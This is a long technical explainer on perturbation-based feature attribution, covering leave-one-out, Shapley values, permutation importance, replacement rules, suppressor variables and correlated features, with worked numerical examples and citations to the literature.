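# Perturbation-based feature attribution: its assumptions and when they mislead

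## What perturbation-based attribution measures

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining machine-learning models. Each technique alters or removes some of a model's inputs, called features, and records how the output changes. It then uses those changes to give each feature a score, which should reflect how much that feature mattered. These techniques don't need access to the model's internals, so the same procedure works on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial system that only returns answers. The best-known techniques are permutation importance, leave-one-out and the many approximations to the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory.

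Perturbation-based attribution treats a model as a function f that takes d features and returns a number. In a credit model, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and years at the same address, and the number might be an estimated probability of default. A classifier with many classes also fits this description once someone picks the class to explain.

Simple functions hardly need perturbation-based attribution. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients already show what each feature does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that deep networks and large collections of decision trees contain too many operations for anyone to read off a feature's role in this way.

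People want attribution scores partly for legal reasons. Chen and colleagues mention the "right to explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that US lenders must give applicants they reject. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, add that explanations can build user trust, suggest ways to improve the model, and help people understand the process being modeled. Medicine is a common test case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, explained a model's prediction that one patient's breast cancer would not recur, attributing most of it to the low number of positive lymph nodes. They report that oncologists found such explanations very useful, although their experiments measured only running time and approximation error.

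### Keeping some features and replacing the rest

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value. If D is the full set of features and S is the subset to keep, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest are replaced. Then v(D) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is replaced. The replacement rule (a fixed reference value, random draws from the data, or draws consistent with the kept features) can change every attribution score.

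Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery time in minutes as 10 + 3 × kilometres + 2 × stops on the way. This function is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature. One order involves 4 kilometres and 5 stops. The reference is an order with 1 kilometre and 1 stop. Two features have four subsets, which give four values:

| Features kept | Input to the model | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
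| none | 1 km, 1 stop | 15 |
| distance | 4 km, 1 stop | 24 |
| stops | 1 km, 5 stops | 23 |
| both | 4 km, 5 stops | 32 |

Leave-one-out removes one feature from the complete input and records the drop, v(D) − v(D∖{i}). This gives 32 − 23 = 9 minutes for distance and 32 − 24 = 8 for stops. Add-one-in starts with every feature removed, restores one, and records the change, v({i}) − v(∅). This gives 24 − 15 = 9 for distance and 23 − 15 = 8 for stops.

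The Shapley value also covers everything between those two extremes. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it by lining up the players of a game in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and taking the amount that each player can expect to add to the players ahead. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee joins the others. With features as players and v as the profit, the score of feature i is

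φᵢ = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S, which game theorists call a marginal contribution. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange the features before i, (d − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and d! orders in total. With three features, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each of the two single features 1/6, and the pair 1/3. With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2, so the score is ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9 for distance and 8 for stops.

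All three methods agree here because the function is additive. Restoring a feature has the same effect whatever else is present, so any average of those effects is the same. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. With the reference order in place of the mean, that is 3 × (4 − 1) = 9. Their corollary, as printed, sets the base value to the model's constant term, 10 in this example, but the base and the scores would then sum to 27 instead of the model's output of 32. The base must be the output at the reference, 15. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, report that their method is equivalent to those commonly used for additive models.

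Shapley scores always add up to v(D) − v(∅), in this case 9 + 8 = 32 − 15. This property is called efficiency. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that leave-one-out and add-one-in have most of the Shapley value's other formal properties. For instance, two features that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. The two methods lack efficiency, so although their scores add up to v(D) − v(∅) for the courier's function, they may not for other functions.

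### One prediction or many, output or error

The distance score of 9 minutes is local because it describes one order. An order from 1 kilometre away would get a distance score of zero, even though the model depends on distance just as much. A global score describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For a linear model, the coefficient itself, here 3 minutes per kilometre, is a natural global score.

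Scores also differ in what v measures. It can be the output, as above, or the accuracy of the output, usually expressed as minus the error so that helpful features raise it. The two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose the order actually took 23 minutes, so the full prediction of 32 was 9 minutes too high. Setting the distance to its reference value lowers the output to 23 and removes the error. Distance therefore added 9 minutes to both the prediction and the error, which gives it a score of +9 for output and −9 for accuracy. Someone who wants to know why the app displayed 32 needs the first score, while someone repairing the model needs the second.

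Permutation importance is a global score of effect on the error. It takes a dataset with known answers and a trained model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on the dataset.
2. Shuffle one feature's values between examples, leaving everything else in place.
3. Measure the error again. The rise is the feature's score.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced permutation importance for forests of decision trees that vote on an answer, where each tree trains on a random sample of the data. He shuffled each feature among the examples that a tree had not trained on and reported the percentage increase in misclassification. In one dataset, the task was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all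 16. In the notation above, permutation importance is leave-one-out with v as minus the error on the dataset and other examples' values as replacements. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, credit the version that works on any model to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici in 2019.

The difference between a feature's effect on a model's output and its effect on the model's error is clearest when the model has fitted noise. In their 2010 experiments, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained classifiers on a synthetic dataset in which no feature was related to the label. Some of the classifiers overfitted, and the local scores showed the patterns they had learned. Those scores were correct as measures of effect on the output. Permutation importance on fresh data should be near zero for every feature of such a model, because its accuracy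 there is already at chance level.

Some global scores describe the data more than any particular model. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines importance through the lowest error that any predictor could reach with a given subset of features. Its "marginal importance" is an add-one-in score, and its "conditional importance" is a leave-one-out score. These names can be confusing because "marginal" and "conditional" are also the usual names for two replacement rules. Computing such scores often involves training a new model without the feature, so a feature that the original model ignores can still score highly. A feature that merely correlates with the real signal can also have a high add-one-in score, even if it adds nothing once the other features are present.

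### Redundant and complementary features

On additive functions the choice of method makes little difference. The simplest functions where it does matter take two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND, OR and XOR are not additive. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output of AND by 0 when x₂ is 0 and by 1 when x₂ is 1. For OR the changes are 1 and 0, and for XOR they are 1 and −1. An additive function would change by the same amount in both cases. The interaction is the part of the output that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. A method that gives each feature one number has to either divide the interaction among the features or leave it out.

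Complementary features are all necessary for the output, like the inputs of AND when both are 1. In Shapley's example of a glove market, a left and a right glove sell together for a dollar, but an odd glove is worth nothing. XOR is a more awkward case of complementarity. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way, since you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of only one switch.

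Features are redundant when each is enough on its own to produce the output, like the inputs of OR when both are 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used "1 OR 1" to show what goes wrong when a method masks one value at a time. The output stays 1 whichever value is masked, so the method assigns no importance to either. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe the reverse problem, in which complementary features look weak because each is used alone to make the prediction.

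Whether features are redundant or complementary depends on the input as well as the function. The features of AND, the textbook complementary function, are redundant when both are 0, because either zero alone is enough to make the output 0.

The data can also be redundant, as when one column gives a temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit. Breiman found a milder case in a diabetes dataset, where variable 8 ranked second in permutation importance, behind variable 2. Adding variable 8 to a forest that already used variable 2 lowered the test error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, while adding the third-ranked variable instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2.

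Real problems mix complementarity and redundancy, as the glove market does on a small scale. The market has one left glove and two right gloves, each with a different owner. The left glove complements either right glove, and the right gloves are redundant with each other. Of the six possible orders of arrival, the left glove completes the pair in four and each right glove in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 of a dollar for the left glove and 1/6 of a dollar for each right glove.

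### Origins, and the choices behind a score

The Shapley value was introduced in game theory in 1953, and Breiman developed his 2001 measure without drawing on that field. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied game theory to single predictions by treating feature values as players. Their 2010 paper replaced the full sum over subsets with a random sample of orders. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and argued that only Shapley values give that form three properties they considered desirable. They named the resulting scores SHAP and proposed KernelSHAP, an estimator that fits a weighted additive model to sampled subsets. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, reformulates their definitions and then formally proves the two main theorems.

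*Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) fits 26 published methods into one scheme and recombines the parts to build more than 60 new ones. The scheme describes each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. In practice, it helps to split the summary into which removals a method tries and how it averages them, and to consider how much computation the method needs. Occlusion, the first of three methods compared here, removes one feature at a time by setting it to zero and is common for images.

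| Method | Replacement | Removals tried | Averaging | Evaluations of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | zero | one feature at a time | none, a single difference | d + 1 |
| Permutation importance | values from other examples | one feature at a time | over the examples in the dataset | d + 1, each on a full dataset |
| KernelSHAP | draws from the data that ignore the kept features | sampled subsets of all sizes | Shapley weights | as many as the user allows |

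Sampling is common because an exact Shapley value requires v for all 2ᵈ subsets (see the last column), or 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features. When the replacements are random draws, each v(S) is itself an average over many model calls.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want studies to report such choices next to the scores. They cite a 2022 comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things.

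Which of those things to measure depends on how the score will be used. A borrower who was refused a loan needs a local score of effect on the output. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) recommends scores for a whole population over scores for single cases in epidemiology and in scientific discovery generally. An engineer looking for a corrupted input column needs a score of effect on the error, because a local score of effect on the output could rank that column first without showing that it was increasing the error.

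## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

The main ways to handle a removed feature are to set it to a fixed reference value, draw it from its overall distribution (marginal replacement), draw it from its distribution given the remaining features (conditional replacement), or train a new model without it. These methods require anywhere from one model call to one training run per subset of features. For the same model and input, the choice of method can determine whether a feature appears to matter at all.

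### A fixed reference value

With a fixed reference, like the 1-kilometre order in the courier example, each v(S) needs a single model call and involves no randomness. The scores account for the difference between the model's output for this input and its output at the reference. This assumes that a reference value can adequately represent a missing feature, which fails when the feature's actual value equals its reference value.

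AND outputs 0 at the input (1, 0) because x₂ is 0, and changing x₂ to 1 would change the output to 1. But if the reference value is also 0, removing x₂ leaves the input unchanged. The table gives v(S) under two reference values and under uniform random bits.

| Features kept | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 1) | Uniform random bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
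| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 1/8, −3/8 |

With the zero reference, every v(S) is 0, so both features score 0 however the differences are averaged. With random bits, adding x₂ first lowers the expected output from 1/4 to 0, and adding it after x₁ lowers it from 1/2 to 0. The average of these two changes gives x₂ a score of −3/8. The score of x₁ is positive because a 1 in that position makes an output of 1 more likely when x₂ is unknown.

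Zero is also an arbitrary value for many features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zeros reference, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep the model equivalent. Using the mean as the reference removes this dependence on coding, but the model must then evaluate someone who is half male and half female. In images, pixels that match the reference get no credit, whichever single reference is used.

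Sometimes a reference is chosen deliberately to keep certain features out of the explanation. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest that an explanation for an applicant who was refused a loan could use a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change. Age then scores zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

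### Marginal draws

Averaging over many references avoids having to choose one. Marginal replacement picks a random row of the dataset, regardless of the kept features' values, and copies the removed features from it. The resulting Shapley values equal the average of the fixed-reference Shapley values over all rows of the dataset. In the AND example, the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) give zero for both features, (0, 1) gives 1/2 and −1/2, and (1, 1) gives 0 and −1. Their averages are the 1/8 and −3/8 in the table.

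Drawing replacement values from 100 rows takes 100 times as much computation as using one reference. The scores describe how the output responds, on average, when someone sets certain inputs and leaves the others to vary as they usually do. Using this method to approximate conditional replacement assumes that the removed features are independent of the kept ones. Copying all the removed features from the same row preserves the correlations among them. Some versions draw each feature separately, which can change the scores because it also treats the removed features as independent of one another. For example, if two bits are always equal and each value is equally common, the average output of AND is 1/2 over real rows, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, but 1/4 over separately drawn bits.

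### Conditional draws and retraining

Conditional replacement draws values for the removed features from cases that share the values of the kept ones. If the kept features include a height of two metres, the replacement body weights come from very tall people. v(S) is then the expected output given only the values of the features in S, and a feature's score measures how much one can learn about the output from that feature's value.

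Estimating a separate distribution for every subset of features is difficult. Averaging over rows that match exactly works badly, because few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which each value in an input occurs nowhere else in the data. Keeping any one feature then leaves a single matching row, the input itself. The first feature in any order therefore gets the whole difference from the model's average output, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

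Chen and colleagues compare several remedies. Accepting near matches requires a definition of similarity. Assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution gives quick formulas, but their results can be badly wrong if the assumption is false. They prefer to train an additional network, either to generate plausible values for the missing features or to predict the original model's output directly from a partial input. They warn that any such estimate is hard to check, because nobody knows the true conditional averages outside simple synthetic data.

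Retraining needs no replacement values. It trains a new model on each subset S of the features, and v(S) is that model's output or accuracy. A hospital can use this to decide whether to keep paying for a blood test, given everything else it records. Leave-one-out requires one new model per feature, while exact Shapley values require one for every subset. If every model made the best possible predictions from its features, retraining would give the same v(S) as conditional replacement. Real models fall short of this in different ways, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to treat retraining results as an explanation of the original model.

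The replacement options differ most clearly when one feature copies another. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and x₁ takes each of its two values equally often. The model is f = x₁, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Marginal and conditional replacement differ only in the row where x₂ is kept and x₁ is removed. Marginal replacement draws x₁ afresh, while conditional replacement sets x₁ to 1, the only value consistent with x₂. Retraining on a label equal to x₁ also gives each feature 1/4, because a model trained on the copy predicts just as well.

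### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Researchers disagreed in 2019 and 2020 about whether x₂ should get its 1/4. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and treated marginal draws as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analysed this same copied-feature example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and argued that marginal draws were correct and that the conditional definition was wrong. They distinguished a real attribute, such as a person's income, from the number typed into the program. The typed numbers cause the output, however the real attributes affect one another. Setting one typed number doesn't change the others, so the others should be drawn independently of it. Typing a different x₂ into f = x₁ doesn't change the output, so by this argument x₂ must score zero.

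Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical argument. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a lender from using a certain feature, and the lender's model doesn't use it. Conditional scores may still give that feature substantial credit and lead an auditor to believe the lender broke the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi saw unused features get such credit in a diabetes model trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of ten features, and conditional replacement gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

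The best argument for conditional scores is that they can reveal the use of a proxy. A lender can drop a forbidden column and use a close proxy, such as a postcode, instead. The forbidden feature then gets a marginal score of zero, which is true of the formula but misleading about the lending. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) left body mass index out of a linear model of five-year mortality that used data on 25,535 people. It still received conditional credit because it was correlated with the other features. They concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find proxies. Conditional scores also look the same for a harmless correlation and a deliberate proxy, so an auditor needs further evidence to tell them apart.

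Chen, Janizek and their colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they ran an experiment to support each side. The experiment supporting marginal scores used a linear model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly certain in advance, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. The experiment shows that marginal scores predict the effect of editing the model's inputs, but not that a borrower could make those edits one at a time.

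Their other experiment was about discovering genes. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Marginal scores give the dropped genes zero, even if the lasso kept the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the ranking. But marginal scores did about as well once the team switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Conditional scores still describe the model's output, so they can't be a better guide to biology than the model is.

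The division has lasted. Chen et al. (2022) recommend both kinds of score, for different purposes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise treat them as separate value functions that agree when features are independent. Li and Ting (2025) accept that marginal methods describe a model's behaviour over its whole input space, but see little practical use in that compared with describing its behaviour on realistic data.

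*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a causal approach, scoring features by what would happen if someone changed the attribute in the world and its consequences followed. If a common cause produces both x₁ and its copy x₂, changing x₂ doesn't affect x₁, and the scores equal the marginal ones. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ changes x₁ too, and each feature gets 1/4. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. But this approach depends on the causal diagram, and people seldom know it.

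### Suppressor variables

In the copied-feature example, the model ignored x₂ even though it was informative about the label. A model can also rely on a feature that is uninformative on its own. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1. One sensor records x₁ = z + n, where n is noise, and another records only the noise, so x₂ = n. x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ uses it to cancel the noise and recover z exactly. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

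Let n also be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and take the case z = 1 and n = −1. The input is then x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the output is 1. Marginal Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which attributes the whole prediction to a feature unrelated to the label. Conditional Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither value alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. Retraining without x₂ lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, so leave-one-out with retraining also gives x₂ a nonzero score.

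A method that is faithful to the model cannot avoid this. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is −1, the opposite of the output for the input above. The two inputs have the same x₁, so only x₂ can account for the difference.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, regard such scores as a fault. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They derive formulas for common attribution methods on a version of the two-sensor problem with normally distributed noise. Permutation importance with squared error gives the suppressor a score of 2α²c²s₁², where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁, and α is the model's weight on x₁. This score is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. Marginal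 and conditional Shapley values also fail the criterion. The model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature.

A few methods did give the suppressor zero. One of them averages the model's output over all cases that share a given value of one feature, which amounts to add-one-in with conditional replacement. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to their use of the correlations in the data, but conditional Shapley values also use the correlations and don't give the suppressor zero. The successful methods all relate each feature to the output or the label without holding the other features fixed. They would therefore give zero to both inputs of XOR when the bits are random, because each input on its own is unrelated to the output. The proposed definition would also call both inputs unimportant. Wilming and colleagues leave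 interacting features to future work.

Their definition suits someone searching for disease markers, who would waste time on a gene that only helps cancel measurement noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can alter the model's output without affecting the real outcome, so a patient gains nothing from acting on it. But an engineer maintaining the two sensors needs to know that the model relies on the noise sensor. If that sensor breaks, the predictions fail, and a score of zero would hide the reason.

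In the same research group's simulations for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, permutation importance and several other methods all failed to dismiss suppressors. The paper acknowledges that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the work to 64-by-64-pixel images in which a classifier must recognise four-block shapes laid over white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels can act as suppressors that help the model subtract noise from pixels inside the shape.

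Clark and colleagues compared 16 methods on three kinds of model, counting a score as correct if it fell on the shapes. In most cases the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a plain edge-detection filter, which ignores the model, beat nearly all of them in two of the four tasks. One of these was an XOR task in which, within each class, each shape is bright in half the images and dark in the other half. No single pixel of a shape is therefore associated with the label, and these pixels count as important only because Clark and colleagues also accept features that determine the label by construction. The results are a reason not to read score maps as maps of the relevant object. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because a model may in fact use the background pixels that receive scores.

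### Off-distribution inputs

Marginal draws and fixed references both create combinations of values that never occur together, such as a newborn's weight with an adult's height. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning that they lie outside the data on which the model learned. Training gives the model no reason to behave sensibly there, and its accuracy on real cases says nothing about whether it does. (Shuffling a column for permutation importance creates the same kind of input.)

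The copied feature shows how much this can matter. Suppose f = x₁, and g equals f on every binary input except (1, 0), where g returns 10. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur in the data, so no test on real data could distinguish the two models. At (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are 1/2 and 0 for f, but 2.75 and −2.25 for g. The conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models. Someone can exploit this gap by building a model that relies on a sensitive feature for real cases but looks harmless on the artificial inputs that an attribution method feeds it.

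Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved limits on how far scores can move under each rule, assuming v(S) is calculated exactly. When two models are explained on the same input using Shapley values or leave-one-out, the distance between their sets of scores is at most 2√d times the largest gap between the models' outputs, where d is the number of features. With fixed references or marginal draws, the largest gap is taken over all possible inputs, but with conditional draws it is taken only over inputs that can occur. The models f and g give the same output on every input that can occur, so their conditional scores cannot differ. Their largest gap over all inputs is 9, so the limit for their marginal scores is 2√2 × 9, or about 25. The actual distance is about 3.2, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

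The ranking of the rules reverses when the model stays the same and the input changes slightly. The scores can then move by at most 2√d times the size of the change, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule:

| Replacement rule | Constant when the input changes | Inputs that count when the model changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reference | L | all |
| Marginal draws | L | all |
| Conditional draws | L + 2BM | only those that can occur |

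L is the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input, and B is the largest size of any output. M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features shifts as the kept features change. It is zero for independent features and grows as features become more redundant. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M ≈ 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and M ≈ 5 at 0.99. For a classifier whose outputs are probabilities, B is 1, so the extra term 2BM rises from about 1.2 to 10. The stability guarantee for conditional scores is therefore weakest when features are strongly correlated, which is the reason for using conditional scores in the first place. The part due to the model is easier to reduce. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights gave more stable scores under all three rules.

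### Scoring without altered inputs

Li and Ting's definition of a valid attribution rules out off-distribution inputs by requiring unmodified data drawn from the distribution on which the model operates. Marginal SHAP doesn't meet this requirement. Shapley values with retraining do, but they take a prohibitive amount of computation. Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, uses a dataset and the model's predictions on it to score each feature separately, without replacing any. The feature's score is the estimated density of its value among examples with the same predicted class, minus its density among all other examples. A word that is common in reviews the model classifies as positive and rare elsewhere gets a high score in a positive review.

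DFAX needs no further calls to the model, and in Li and Ting's timing comparison it was often orders of magnitude faster than other methods. To test accuracy, they masked features from the highest score downwards and tracked the predicted probability of the original class, which should fall quickly if the scores are good. Averaged over ten datasets, the area under this curve was 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the best competing method, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for random scores. However, they masked features with random noise, which creates the kind of altered inputs that their definition excludes. Li and Ting defend this on the grounds that they used the noise only for evaluation, but the results then measure how well DFAX predicts a model's response to unrealistic inputs, which is not the aim they set.

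The worked examples also show what DFAX leaves out. With exact probabilities, it gives the noise sensor a score of zero, as Wilming and colleagues would want. It gives x₁ and its unused copy equal scores, so the scores don't show which one the model reads. For XOR with random bits, it gives both inputs zero because each value of either input is equally common in the two classes.

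## Running permutation importance when features are correlated

Permutation importance runs the same way whether or not the features are correlated, but correlation affects what the scores mean, and with some models it makes them wrong.

### The procedure

1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out the rest.
2. Choose an error measure and record how much the held-out error rises when one feature's column is shuffled.
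3. Repeat the shuffle, for instance ten times, and average the rises.
4. Put the column back and move on to the next feature.
5. For a confidence interval, repeat all of this on several random splits of the data, training a new model each time.

The data are held out because a feature that only helped the model memorise noise can get a high score on the training data. The score also depends on the error measure. With accuracy, a shuffle that makes a classifier less confident without changing any predicted class gives a score of zero. *LUCID* (2026) defines permutation importance by comparing the predictions after shuffling with the original predictions rather than with the labels, so the score measures the feature's effect on the output.

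The repeats in step 3 only average out the randomness of the shuffle. Step 5 is meant to show how much the score would change with other training data. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on an R package, similarly distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning algorithm. The random splits share most of their training examples, so their scores are not independent, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval that is much too narrow. A standard correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, replaces the factor 1/m in the variance of the mean, where m is the number of splits, with 1/m + (test examples ÷ training examples). For 15 splits that each hold out a third of the data, this makes the interval about 2.9 times as wide. Burk and colleagues describe the corrected interval's coverage as improved but still imperfect.

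### The score for an additive function

Suppose the label is Y = f(X) + ε, where f is a sum of terms f₁(X₁) + … + f_d(X_d) and ε is independent noise with mean zero. Suppose also that the model has learned f exactly. Before the shuffle, its mean squared error is the variance of the noise. Shuffling feature j replaces X_j with X_j′, a value from another example. All the other terms cancel, so the new error is

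E[(f_j(X_j) − f_j(X_j′) + ε)²] = 2 Var f_j(X_j) + Var ε

The score is therefore 2 Var f_j(X_j), twice the variance of the feature's own term. It doesn't depend on correlations between features because the other features' terms have dropped out. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre proved this result in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013).

In the courier example, where each kilometre adds 3 minutes and each stop adds 2, suppose distances have a standard deviation of 2 kilometres and stops a standard deviation of 3. Both terms then have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so each feature scores 2 × 36 = 72 squared minutes. The factor of 2 arises because shuffling replaces a term with an unrelated one that varies just as much. Setting the term to its average would raise the error by only 36. If every order had the same number of stops, the stops feature would score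 zero, although the model would still add 2 minutes per stop.

Example data from Burk and colleagues can be used to check the formula. The label is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise with variance 0.04. Feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own, and x₄ is irrelevant. If each feature has variance 1, the formula gives 8 for x₁, 2 for x₃ and 0 for the others. Burk and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model and measured the fall in R², the share of the label's variance that a model explains. Dividing the formula's values by the label's variance of 5.04 gives expected falls of 1.59 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₃, and they measured 1.62 and 0.38. A fall of more than 1 means that the predictions made with x₁ shuffled were worse than always predicting the average label.

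The score measures how much the model's error depends on each row having its own value of x₁. It doesn't show the direction of the effect, or how much accuracy a model retrained without x₁ would lose, since that model could use x₂ as a partial substitute. The formula also fails when x₁ interacts with other features, because the other features' terms no longer cancel.

### Redundant features can lower every score

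The formula holds f fixed, but correlation affects which f training produces. Gregorutti and colleagues worked out a case with two normally distributed features of variance 1, each with covariance τ with the label and correlation c with the other. The best model gives each feature a weight of τ/(1 + c), so each scores 2(τ/(1 + c))². With τ = 0.5, the score is 0.50 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.14 when c = 0.9. With ten such features and c = 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.006 each. The scores fall because the model relies less on each feature, even though each feature's covariance with the label is unchanged.

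This can reverse a ranking. An independent third feature with a covariance of only 0.3 scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, ahead of both members of the correlated pair. Discarding the lowest-scoring features in one step could therefore remove both correlated features. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend discarding one feature at a time, each time fitting a new model and recalculating the scores. After one of the pair is removed, the other's score rises from 0.14 to 0.50.

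scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example in the documentation of a widely used Python library, shows an extreme case. A random forest of 100 trees classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy on test data. Yet no single shuffle lowers its accuracy by more than 0.012, even on the training data, and on the test data the changes look like chance. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that an accurate model uses none of its features. In fact many of the features are near-duplicates, so the forest still has the information after any one shuffle.

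The example then groups the features by the correlation between their rank orders, keeps one feature from each group and trains a new forest. Its accuracy is still 97%, which confirms that the discarded features were redundant. The new forest has fewer features that can substitute for a permuted one, so its permutation scores are more informative, but they describe a different model. The code keeps whichever feature of each group comes first in the dataset, so a high score for that feature is best read as a score for its group.

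### Extrapolation can raise them

Shuffling can also make correlated features look too important, because it creates off-distribution inputs on which the model has to extrapolate. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested this on data for which they knew the right answer. The label was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1:

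| Feature | x₁ to x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

All the features were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. In each simulation, Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and linear models on 2,000 examples. They then averaged the importance ranks across simulations. Under the additive formula, x₁ to x₅ should tie in importance at either correlation.

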